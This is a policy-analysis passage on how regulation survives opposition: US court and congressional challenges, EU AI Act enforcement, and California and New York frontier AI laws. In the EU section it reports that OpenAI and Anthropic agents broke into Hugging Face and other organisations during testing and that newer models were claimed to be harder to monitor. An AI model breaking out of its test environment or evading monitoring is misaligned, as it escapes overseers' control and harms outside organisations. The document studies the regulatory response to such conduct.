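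The Trump administration considered weakening the new ban on chrysotile asbestos. In June 2025 the EPA asked the court to pause the lawsuits against the ban while the agency reconsidered it, which was expected to take 30 months, according to Chemical Processing's *EPA Seeks Delay to Potentially Overturn Chrysotile Asbestos Ban* (2025). The EPA dropped the plan the following month. On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge, both from industry and from unions that wanted a stricter rule. National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA's Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing* (2026) explains that no challenger had given evidence that the rule would harm it or its members. The ban stands, but the court did not decide whether it was lawful.

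The 2016 reform may also have removed less of the burden than Congress intended. In September 2026 another panel of the same court threw out the EPA's rule on methylene chloride, a solvent in paint strippers. The panel required the agency to assess each use of a chemical separately and to restrict it only "to the extent necessary". National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval* (2026) warns that the ruling could disrupt chemical regulation as much as the asbestos decision did.

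### The ergonomics rule

Opponents with enough votes can undo a restriction without a legal argument. In November 2000 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued a rule requiring employers to correct hazardous jobs once workers reported injuries from lifting or repetitive work. The agency had started work on the rule in 1990, and Congress had delayed it with conditions in budget laws. OSHA expected annual costs of $4.5 billion and benefits of $9.1 billion, but some business groups put the costs above $100 billion.

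The rule took effect on 16 January 2001, four days before George W. Bush became president. Republicans then used the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which lets a simple majority in each chamber cancel a recent rule if the president agrees. Senators cannot block a resolution under the Act with a filibuster, the tactic of prolonging debate that normally lets 41 of them stop a bill. The Senate voted to cancel the rule by 56 to 44 on 6 March, the House did so by 223 to 206 the next day, and Bush signed the resolution two weeks later.

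The act also bars an agency from issuing a rule that is "substantially the same" unless Congress passes a new law allowing it. Nobody knows how different a replacement must be, which gives an agency a good reason not to spend years writing one, and OSHA has never issued another ergonomics rule. But presidents rarely sign a repeal of their own agencies' rules, so this method mostly threatens rules finished late in an outgoing administration. Congress did not use it successfully again until 2017, after another change of party in the White House.

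### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

A president who cannot repeal a law can try to remove the people who enforce it. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau after the 2008 crash to regulate products such as mortgages and credit cards. In September 2024 it had 1,755 employees and had committed about $755 million over the year, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Budget bill would cut CFPB funding* (2025).

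In February 2025 Russell Vought, the acting director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, announced plans to cut its staff by 90%. The employees' union sued, and Judge Amy Berman Jackson blocked the layoffs. Congress then lowered the maximum the bureau could draw from the Federal Reserve that year from about $823 million to $446 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law, Provisions Related to CFPB Funding* (2025).

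In November the Justice Department went further by challenging the bureau's funding. By law the money comes from the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings", which the department argued meant profits, and the Federal Reserve had lacked those since 2022. Jackson rejected this theory, and in March 2026 a California judge called it a "transparent attempt" to close the agency, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Federal judge rules CFPB must continue to ask Federal Reserve for funds* (2026). *Why Judge Jackson is wrong* (2026), in the same publication, defends the theory, arguing that her reading conflicts with the constitutional rule that Congress must approve spending. But Congress approved this funding when it created the bureau, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 2024.

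The administration's next plan would have cut the staff from 1,174 to 556. In June 2026 an appeals court refused to let it go ahead (ABA Banking Journal, *Court declines to consider request to cut CFPB workforce*, 2026). In July Jackson approved an agreement between the bureau and the union to freeze the layoffs until the Senate confirmed a permanent director (Berry, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*, 2026). But about a third of the staff had already gone. The bureau had also told its remaining employees to move to Washington, which Cai expected to drive more of them to resign (*Federal court blocks Trump from enacting new plans to slash consumer watchdog*, 2026).

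The lawsuits saved the bureau's funding and many of its jobs, but they could not make it take enforcement action against companies. By August 2025 it had dropped 17 of its 34 active enforcement cases, PYMNTS reported. In the year to June 2026 it started one public enforcement case, ended 16 existing orders against companies and closed about 40% of its investigations, according to National Law Review's *CFPB's Latest Semiannual Report Highlights a Dramatic Shift* (2026).

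The bureau's new leaders say voluntary settlements help consumers faster. Their main example is the payments company Bilt, which paid more than $250,000 to over 2,000 customers, or about $125 each, without a lawsuit. We can't tell from this example how the bureau would deal with a company that refused to pay.

Ballard Spahr's *The CFPB Has Retreated* (2026) reports that state attorneys general and private lawyers are taking up some of the work abandoned by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The law firm thinks the bureau could regain its former position after the next president takes office in January 2029. A new president could restart enforcement without a new law, but rebuilding the staff would take longer. An AI regulator would be even more vulnerable to staff losses, since the EU team that evaluates general-purpose models began its enforcement work with only 36 people.

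### Major questions and Loper Bright

Since the tobacco case, the Supreme Court has given opponents two stronger arguments that an agency lacks authority. The first is the major questions doctrine, which grew out of O'Connor's remark about economic and political magnitude. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), six justices rejected a plan to move electricity generation from coal to cleaner sources under a little-used section of the Clean Air Act. They held that an agency needs "clear congressional authorization" for a power of vast economic and political significance. They were especially suspicious of the EPA's claim because the agency had found the power in an old law and Congress had repeatedly declined to create a similar programme.

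In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law even if they preferred another. The case was about whether herring fishermen had to pay for the government observers on their boats. Judges must now decide for themselves what a law means, but they may still find that Congress left a choice to the agency, for example by telling it to define a term or do what is "appropriate".

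Lower courts have upheld some regulations and blocked others under these two rulings. In September 2024 the Fifth Circuit upheld a Labor Department rule on overtime pay, because a 1938 law gave the department the job of defining which workers were exempt. The court also found the rule too small to count as a major question. In 2023 the same court had used the major questions doctrine against a licence to store nuclear waste, but the Supreme Court later reversed that decision on other grounds. In January 2025 another appeals court used *Loper Bright* to strike down the net neutrality rules, which the Federal Communications Commission had restored the year before. Judges have not agreed on a figure above which a rule counts as major, so companies can raise the argument against almost any expensive rule.

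It is also uncertain how far the major questions doctrine limits presidents. In February 2026, six Supreme Court justices ruled that a 1977 emergency law did not let Trump impose tariffs, but only three of them relied on the doctrine.

### An AI rule that rests on a law from 1950

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that developers report each quarter on training runs above 10²⁶ operations, including their safety test results and how they protected their models' weights. The department relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 and expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies. Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025. The rule never became final, so no court has judged it.

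If a later president revived the rule, developers would invoke the major questions doctrine. They would argue that a law about military production does not mention chatbots, that AI affects the whole economy and that Congress has considered reporting bills without passing one. The department could answer that it has long used the same law to require companies to complete surveys about industries important to defence. It would also point out that a report costs little and does not stop anyone from selling a model. The department has the better argument, but its case would be much weaker if it used the same section to require approval before release.

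Under *Loper Bright*, the dispute would be over the meaning of "industrial base". The act lets the president demand information to study whether the country's industrial base can support its defence. Developers would argue that the term covers factories and suppliers, not a general-purpose model with mostly civilian users. Before 2024, the department could have won by showing that its broader reading was reasonable. Now it would have to persuade the judge that its reading is the best one. Its strongest argument is that the act lets the president demand whatever information is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion". A judge could accept that this lets the president choose what to ask, yet still hold that AI models fall outside the industrial base.

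### When a disclosure duty counts as speech

Developers could also argue that a reporting duty violates the First Amendment, which protects people and companies from being forced to speak as well as from being censored. The government may usually require companies to include "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in their advertising. Judges examine a duty much more strictly if it makes a company express an opinion or repeat the government's message.

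Opponents can get a restriction blocked in court even when a statute clearly requires it. In 2012 an appeals court struck down a rule limiting tobacco advertisements to black text, although Congress had ordered the FDA to reissue it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Final Rule Restricting the Sale and Distribution of Cigarettes*. Congress had also required graphic warnings on cigarette packs. Another court struck down the FDA's first version of these the same year, partly because the pictures seemed designed to provoke emotion rather than inform. A second version survived a First Amendment challenge in 2024, but a Texas judge suspended it in January 2025 on other grounds.

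In 2024 an appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation. The judges thought the requirement forced companies to take positions on controversial subjects. The AI company xAI made a similar argument against another California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but in March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend that law.

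Developers would have a better chance of defeating a duty to explain how a model might endanger society than a duty to report facts, such as the amount of computing used in training or the date of a security breach, because the explanation is closer to an opinion. A requirement to report confidentially to a regulator is also easier to defend than a requirement to report publicly, but outsiders cannot check confidential reports.

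### The case for these checks

Courts also stop regulators from acting unlawfully or carelessly. In the methylene chloride case, the judges found that the EPA had ignored studies that showed less harm and assumed that workers wore no protective equipment. The EPA's exposure limits were about ten times stricter than OSHA's. Chemical Processing's *EPA's Methylene Chloride Ruling Overturned* reports that the American Chemistry Council, an industry group, said the ruling would make the agency use scientific evidence and real working conditions. Toxic-Free Future, a campaign group, replied that the solvent can cause cancer and has killed people. Both can be right, because a regulator can justify its rule badly even when the danger is real. But the judges' point about protective equipment is stronger for factories than for people stripping paint at home, whom the rule also covered.

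The same checks protect regulators from hostile leaders. Judges kept the consumer bureau funded by applying ordinary rules about statutes and reasoned decision-making. *Loper Bright* can also make the law more stable. Under *Chevron*, the Federal Communications Commission adopted net neutrality in 2015, repealed it in 2017 and restored it in 2024, each time claiming that its reading of the same law was reasonable. A developer deciding whether to spend $1 billion on security would prefer a law that the next president cannot reinterpret.

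This is a good argument for judicial review, but not for every remedy. A judge who finds a gap in an agency's reasoning can leave the rule in force while the agency fixes the gap. Companies may then pay to comply with a rule that is later found unlawful, so this remedy is better suited to cases where the agency failed to explain its decision than to those where it lacked the legal power to make it. In 1991 the Fifth Circuit instead cancelled most of the EPA's asbestos ban, and the agency did not try again for decades.

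### Wording that would protect an AI rule

Congress could prevent many of these disputes when it writes the statute.

| Opponents' method | Vulnerable wording | Safer wording |
|---|---|---|
| Deny the power | "The agency may regulate unsafe products" | "The agency may order a developer to withdraw an AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations" |
| Dispute a definition | "Severe risk", with no definition | "Severe risk, as the agency defines it by rule", with limits in the statute |
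| Raise the burden of proof | "The least burdensome restriction" | "A restriction that the agency reasonably finds will reduce the risk, after considering its cost" |
| Claim a right not to speak | "Developers shall publish an assessment of their models' dangers to society" | "Developers shall report test results, incidents and computing used to the agency" |
| Cancel the rule by a quick vote | "The agency shall write a rule on reporting" | "Developers shall report incidents within 72 hours" |
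| Withhold money | "The agency's head may request up to $100 million a year" | "The Treasury shall transfer $100 million to the agency each year" |

The safer reporting clause puts the duty in the statute itself, so Congress cannot use the Congressional Review Act to overturn it. But a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations will miss dangerous models if developers learn to build them with less computing. The statute could therefore explicitly authorize the agency to lower the threshold when tests show that smaller models have the same dangerous abilities, because a judge might not infer that power.

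The wording of a statute cannot make a hostile agency head enforce it vigorously, but Congress could let state attorneys general sue developers under the same statute. They could then enforce the developers' duties even if the federal regulator stopped bringing cases.

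## How did the European Union gain power over frontier AI developers?

The European Union gained its powers over frontier AI developers through a statute, the AI Act, so it relies less than American agencies do on broad readings of old laws. The European Commission, the EU's executive, did not mention general-purpose models when it proposed the Act in April 2021. Legislators added rules for them during nearly three years of negotiation, despite objections from the companies and eventually from the EU's three most populous countries.

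The Commission had modelled the bill on EU product safety law, which covers goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Under that law, manufacturers check a product against legal requirements before selling it, and authorities can take dangerous products off the market. The bill sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and imposed strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. A model that could write poems, screen applicants or help with a cyberattack did not fit this scheme, because its developer had not built it for a particular use.

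The member states' first amendment to the draft AI Act on general-purpose AI systems, in late 2021, largely exempted them. In December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the governments agreed instead to apply some of the Act's duties for high-risk systems to them, and left the details for later. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for separate duties on the developers of foundation models.

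OpenAI had tried to keep its models out of the high-risk category. Commission documents described by Weatherbed in The Verge show that the company asked for several amendments before the Parliament's vote and that legislators adopted some. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not itself high-risk, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. That was a fair criticism of a bill that classified AI systems by their use, but it also gave legislators a reason to write rules specifically for developers.

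### Three governments object

The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had to accept the same text. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules on foundation models. In a joint paper, they proposed codes of conduct instead, under which developers would publish basic facts about their models and face no penalties at first. They argued that the danger came from how people used a model, and that strict rules would hold back European companies.

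France, Germany and Italy could almost have blocked the law by themselves. Blocking a law in the Council takes at least four governments that represent more than 35% of the EU's population. These three represent about 47%, so they needed only one more country, however small.

France and Germany each had a developer to protect. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised the Paris start-up Mistral and held shares in it, lobbied against the rules. Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, had just raised money from large German companies. Italy had no comparable developer, so protecting a domestic developer explains its position less well.

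Negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, although developers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of New York's threshold. Few models exceeded that at the time, and probably none were European.

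The Act included the codes that France, Germany and Italy wanted, but only as a way for companies to show that they were meeting binding duties. All 27 governments endorsed the text in February 2024. Later that month, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which angered members of the Parliament who had heard for months that the rules would hurt a European alternative to the American companies. The Act entered into force in August.

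### The code of practice

The Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but leaves the details to a code of practice. The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities and campaign groups took part. Drafting began in September 2024 and ran past the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025. The final code came out on 10 July (IDPC, *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*), three weeks before developers' duties began.

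Developers had better access to the drafters than most other participants. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, reported that developers had their own workshops with the experts who led the drafting. Google and Meta also publicly criticized the early drafts.

The most disputed change came in March 2025, when the third draft made it optional to assess various risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Politicians who had negotiated the Act protested in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) that this "was never the intention" of their agreement. They partly succeeded. The final code requires developers to examine four dangers in every case: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Under the code, they should also consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for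 other dangers. The sequence of drafts suggests that companies influenced the code, but it does not show which changes they caused.

The code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers* lists some of the ordinary precautions it covers, such as multi-factor authentication and limits on sharing accounts. The chapter also includes duties that few governments had tried before. Developers must normally let independent evaluators examine a model before release and must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

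OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, arguing that it went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and the leading Chinese developers did not sign. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties but must show in some other way that they meet them.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told reporters in November 2026 that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to use outside experts. But the Act requires only testing, which a company could do internally. The code requires outside testing more clearly, so Meta could dispute the requirement more easily than OpenAI could.

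### What the companies managed to postpone

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act's high-risk rules and its rules on general-purpose models for two years. The Commission refused, and the model rules took effect on 2 August 2025 as planned, although the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Mistral signed the code in the same month that it asked for the delay.

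Four months later, the Commission gave way on the high-risk rules and proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that became law in July 2026. The Omnibus delayed the main high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. It also banned, from 2 December 2026, systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

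The Omnibus left the Commission's powers over general-purpose models unchanged, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* predicted during the legislative negotiations. The high-risk rules, which it postponed, would have burdened thousands of European manufacturers, banks and employers, while the model rules mostly burden a few American and Chinese companies. This outcome is consistent with domestic industry having more influence than foreign industry. But the Commission also had a practical reason to postpone only the high-risk rules, because the technical standards that companies needed for them were late.

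Developers still have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to EUbusiness. This grace period matters less as companies replace those models.

### From a question to a fine

The European Commission has had four formal powers to enforce the AI Act's obligations for providers since 2 August 2026. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, it describes technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases that these discussions do not settle.

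| Power | What the Commission can do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers by a deadline | It must state the legal basis and purpose |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Demand access to a model and test it, or appoint experts to do so | The information must be insufficient, or there must be a systemic risk to investigate |
| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Tell a developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Risk reduction requires serious concern based on an evaluation |
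| Fine (Article 101) | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer must first see the preliminary findings and have a chance to reply |

The August requests were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that a company may ignore a simple request about an AI system, such as a chatbot, but can be fined for a misleading answer. Developers of general-purpose models must respond. If one doesn't, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can punish a refusal without proving that the model was dangerous.

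The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or up to €15 million if its turnover is below €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.5 billion for refusing the Commission's request to withdraw a model that can guide an attack on a water utility. It might still decide to pay the fine if the model earns enough. It could also ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine.

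Two outside bodies advise on enforcement. The scientific panel, whose members include Bengio, can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model, and this may lead to an evaluation. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Advisory Forum brings together companies and civil society groups. In November it elected one co-chair from each side: Catarina Santos Nunes of the Portuguese company Starkdata and Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe. Unlike the outside groups in Ayres and Braithwaite's proposal, the Forum's members have no right to read the Commission's case files or to prosecute a developer.

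### Enforcement from August to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first information requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers in the EU. Mondaq's later date cannot be right, because Euractiv and *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) both covered the requests on 26 August.

The Commission sent questions about safety to about ten companies with the most advanced models, and questions about copyright and training data to about twenty others, according to figures Virkkunen gave in October (TVN24, *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). These figures fit Borak's total of more than 30 companies better than Euractiv's claim that the copyright questions alone went to more than 30. The Commission included guidance on outside evaluation with its safety questions. It also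 asked whether models ran in environments they could not break out of, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

On 9 October Virkkunen publicly named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of requests and said that several Chinese companies had received them too, according to dpa's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026). On 14 October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating the two American companies over their agents' break-ins at Hugging Face and other organisations. Constantin cites Euronews as reporting that the companies had volunteered documents but the AI Office found them insufficient.

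Sources disagree about when the Commission first sent formal questions about the break-ins. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said it did so in October. Virkkunen called the earlier requests general and said in Lisbon that the Commission had sent specific questions about the incidents the previous Friday, 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. Her account is safer to rely on because she gave it on the record, although officials may have asked informally before then.

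In November, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which ones affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Uuk reports that it also asked about claims that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

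This is a serious weakness in a system that depends on companies reporting their own failures. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the Parliament, had complained in the summer that the EU learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Stricter reporting deadlines would not solve the problem Virkkunen described, because a developer cannot report an attack it has not noticed.

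On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month, or possibly in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. As of early December, the Commission had therefore not accused either company of breaking the Act or fined them under it.

### Does the Act reach a model still under test?

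OpenAI and Anthropic have a plausible defence. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this exemption probably covers the breach, because the model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal. He also reads the duty to report incidents as applying only to models already on the market.

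A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico read the Act differently. The official said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This principle is sensible, but the exemption contains no such condition. The exemption does exclude "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, so the exclusion does not cover an agent that broke into another company without anyone intending it to.

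The Commission has two better arguments. First, one of the two OpenAI models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe (Digital SME Alliance, *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*). The exemption covers only activity before release, so it should not protect tests of that model. Second, the Act requires developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The companies could reply that this general duty cannot override a specific exemption.

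The timing may give the companies another defence. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, when developers already had duties but the Commission could not yet fine them. A court might not let the Commission punish that conduct afterwards. The Commission would have a stronger case if it showed that poor safeguards had continued after 2 August.

Even if the Commission wins on GPT-5.6 Sol, it would remain doubtful whether the reporting duty covers an escape that involves only unreleased models. Küsters notes that companies run their most demanding tests before release, so the gap covers a particularly dangerous period. Aviation investigators, by contrast, examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. Küsters suggests clarifying the duty through the code or official guidance. That could help with companies that cooperate, but neither the code nor guidance can override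 the Act, so only an amendment would reliably close the gap.

### What made the law possible and what may restrain it

The gap comes from the same product law that made the AI Act possible. Under that law, most duties begin when a product goes on sale. This makes sense for toys, because a faulty toy in a factory laboratory endangers few people, but an AI agent can attack an outside company before anyone buys it. Still, product law gave the Commission a tested template for documentation, inspection and recall, and a legal basis on which no single government had a veto. When ChatGPT made general-purpose models a political issue, legislators already had a bill to amend. This fits Kingdon's theory, though the release of a popular product, rather than a disaster, opened the policy window.

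Europe also had few frontier developers of its own, so most of the costs fell on foreign companies that employed too few people in Europe to worry legislators. Resistance grew in late 2023, once France and Germany had companies they hoped would compete, which supports this explanation. If Mistral had been as large as OpenAI, a fourth government might well have joined the three that resisted.

The EU's 450 million people give developers a strong reason to comply rather than leave. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), the law professor Anu Bradford argues that companies often apply EU rules worldwide because running separate versions of a product costs more. But a developer can also release a model late in Europe or not at all. In 2024, Meta withheld some of its models from Europe because it found European regulation unpredictable.

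European companies and governments also need these models. The EU's cybersecurity plan relied on negotiated access to American models, according to *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The June letter that led Anthropic to switch off two models showed that Washington could interrupt this access. Virkkunen responded that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). A regulator that may need a developer's help against the next cyberattack has a reason to avoid a long fight with that developer. This is a version of Lindblom's structural power, based on access to technology instead of jobs.

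Trade pressure also discourages strict enforcement. Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings to increase the tension. The Democrats' victory in the November elections may weaken him, and the *Financial Times* reports that the EU hopes it will make a global agreement on AI more likely. But Trump still controls most tariff threats. European politicians also worry that strict enforcement would make their own companies less competitive, and the Omnibus showed that this worry can lead them to change a law.

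The Commission also faces pressure to enforce the rules more strongly. In an open letter that Uuk describes, campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to use all their powers, including fines and removal from the market. They warned that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked for enough capacity to check those claims. With so few evaluators, the AI Office could probably pursue a few large cases but not check every developer closely.

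Four months without a fine is too short to show that politics is holding the Commission back, since its first big case against Google took years. A better test will be whether it demands access to the models or opens proceedings if it finds the companies' replies inadequate. If it keeps sending questions instead, trade pressure and dependence on American models will become more likely explanations for the delay, though a staff shortage could also cause it.

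## How did American states pass frontier AI laws against industry opposition?

The sponsors of American state laws on frontier AI succeeded mainly by making developers disclose more instead of stopping them from releasing models. None of these laws lets a regulator order a developer to withdraw a model, a power the European Commission has. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have created something close to that power, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a milder bill, SB 53, and by July 2026 New York and Illinois had similar laws.

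### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, archived in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. The bill would have required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that caused mass casualties or $500 million of damage, and would have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Developers would also have needed a way to shut their models down and an outside audit every year. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's auditing rules and any change to the computing threshold.

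Under the bill, the attorney general could have asked a court to order the developer to stop offering the imagined model that can guide an attack on a water utility, if the likely damage was large enough. For a violation that hurt someone or created an imminent threat, the maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, rising to 30% for later violations. A developer that had spent $1 billion on that computing could have been fined up to $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one.

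OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, as did many start-ups and investors. Critics said the cost of complying would fall hardest on small companies and fear of liability would stop developers from sharing open models. Anthropic asked for changes and then concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk, who owned the rival developer xAI, supported it. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also supported it, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

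The companies won some changes in the legislature. An early version of the bill also covered any model likely to perform as well as one above the computing threshold. Lawmakers removed that clause after technology firms objected, according to a 2026 law review note, *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*. The note adds that the state could have adjusted the bill's computing threshold but not its $100 million cost threshold. It cites a projection that the cost of a training run of 10²⁶ operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029, so the bill would soon have stopped covering runs of that size.

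But the companies could not stop the bill in the legislature. The state Senate had passed it by 32 votes to 1 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024). After the final votes, opponents had to persuade only the governor. He vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, and the California Chamber of Commerce thanked him, saying the bill would have "stifled AI innovation" (CalChamber, 2024).

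Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe. He objected that the bill judged models by size, when small specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in high-risk settings. The point about size is reasonable, but it does not explain why he later signed SB 53, which has the same computing threshold and puts its main duties only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The duties probably mattered more to him. His message also noted early on that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, a concern that Lindblom's theory of structural power would predict.

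### What made SB 53 passable

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted experts to advise the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047, helped lead the group. Its final report, in June 2025, emphasised transparency and incident reporting. Wiener rewrote SB 53 the next month to include the report's findings, and MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report gave him the go-ahead. Newsom would have found it awkward to veto recommendations he had asked for. Newsom's staff also helped refine the text, and Wiener thanked the governor for this in the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence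 industry* (2025).

SB 53 dropped SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases, along with its shutdown requirement, annual audit and Board of Frontier Models. It also dropped provisions that would have made data centres check customers who rented enough computing to train a covered model, and would have let the attorney general demand a developer's unredacted safety plan. The deadline for reporting incidents grew from 72 hours to 15 days. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and it applies only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish a report about it but faces no fine under the act for failing to do so.

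The law did add some duties. Large developers must send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and they may not make misleading statements about how they manage such risks. It also kept protections for whistleblowers.

These narrower duties helped split the industry. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, while OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it. OpenAI had asked Newsom to let developers comply by following federal or European arrangements instead. The legislature noted in the act that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. The law therefore required little new work from them but made competitors that disclosed less disclose more, so a company like Anthropic had a commercial reason to support it as well as a public one.

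The expert report, the milder duties and Anthropic's support all came at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. New York is a partial test of the report's effect, because its governor had no expert report of her own to follow.

### New York before and after the governor's changes

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version, which resembled SB 1047, barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Developers also had to let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division see their unredacted safety plans.

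Sources disagree about whether New York's RAISE Act required regular audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists an annual outside audit. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes a single audit, due when a developer became large enough for the law to cover it.

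After the technology industry lobbied, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed scaling back New York's RAISE Act (Ha, 2025, *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*). Her stated objection was that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed it on 19 December 2025 on condition that lawmakers pass the changes she wanted, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, replaced the bill's definitions with California's. They also removed any audit requirement and the ban on risky releases, and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

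New York still got a stronger law than California, with a shorter reporting deadline and a new office that large developers must pay for. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that California gave its agency no general power to write rules. New York officials, by contrast, can clarify a vague phrase in the law without going back to the legislature.

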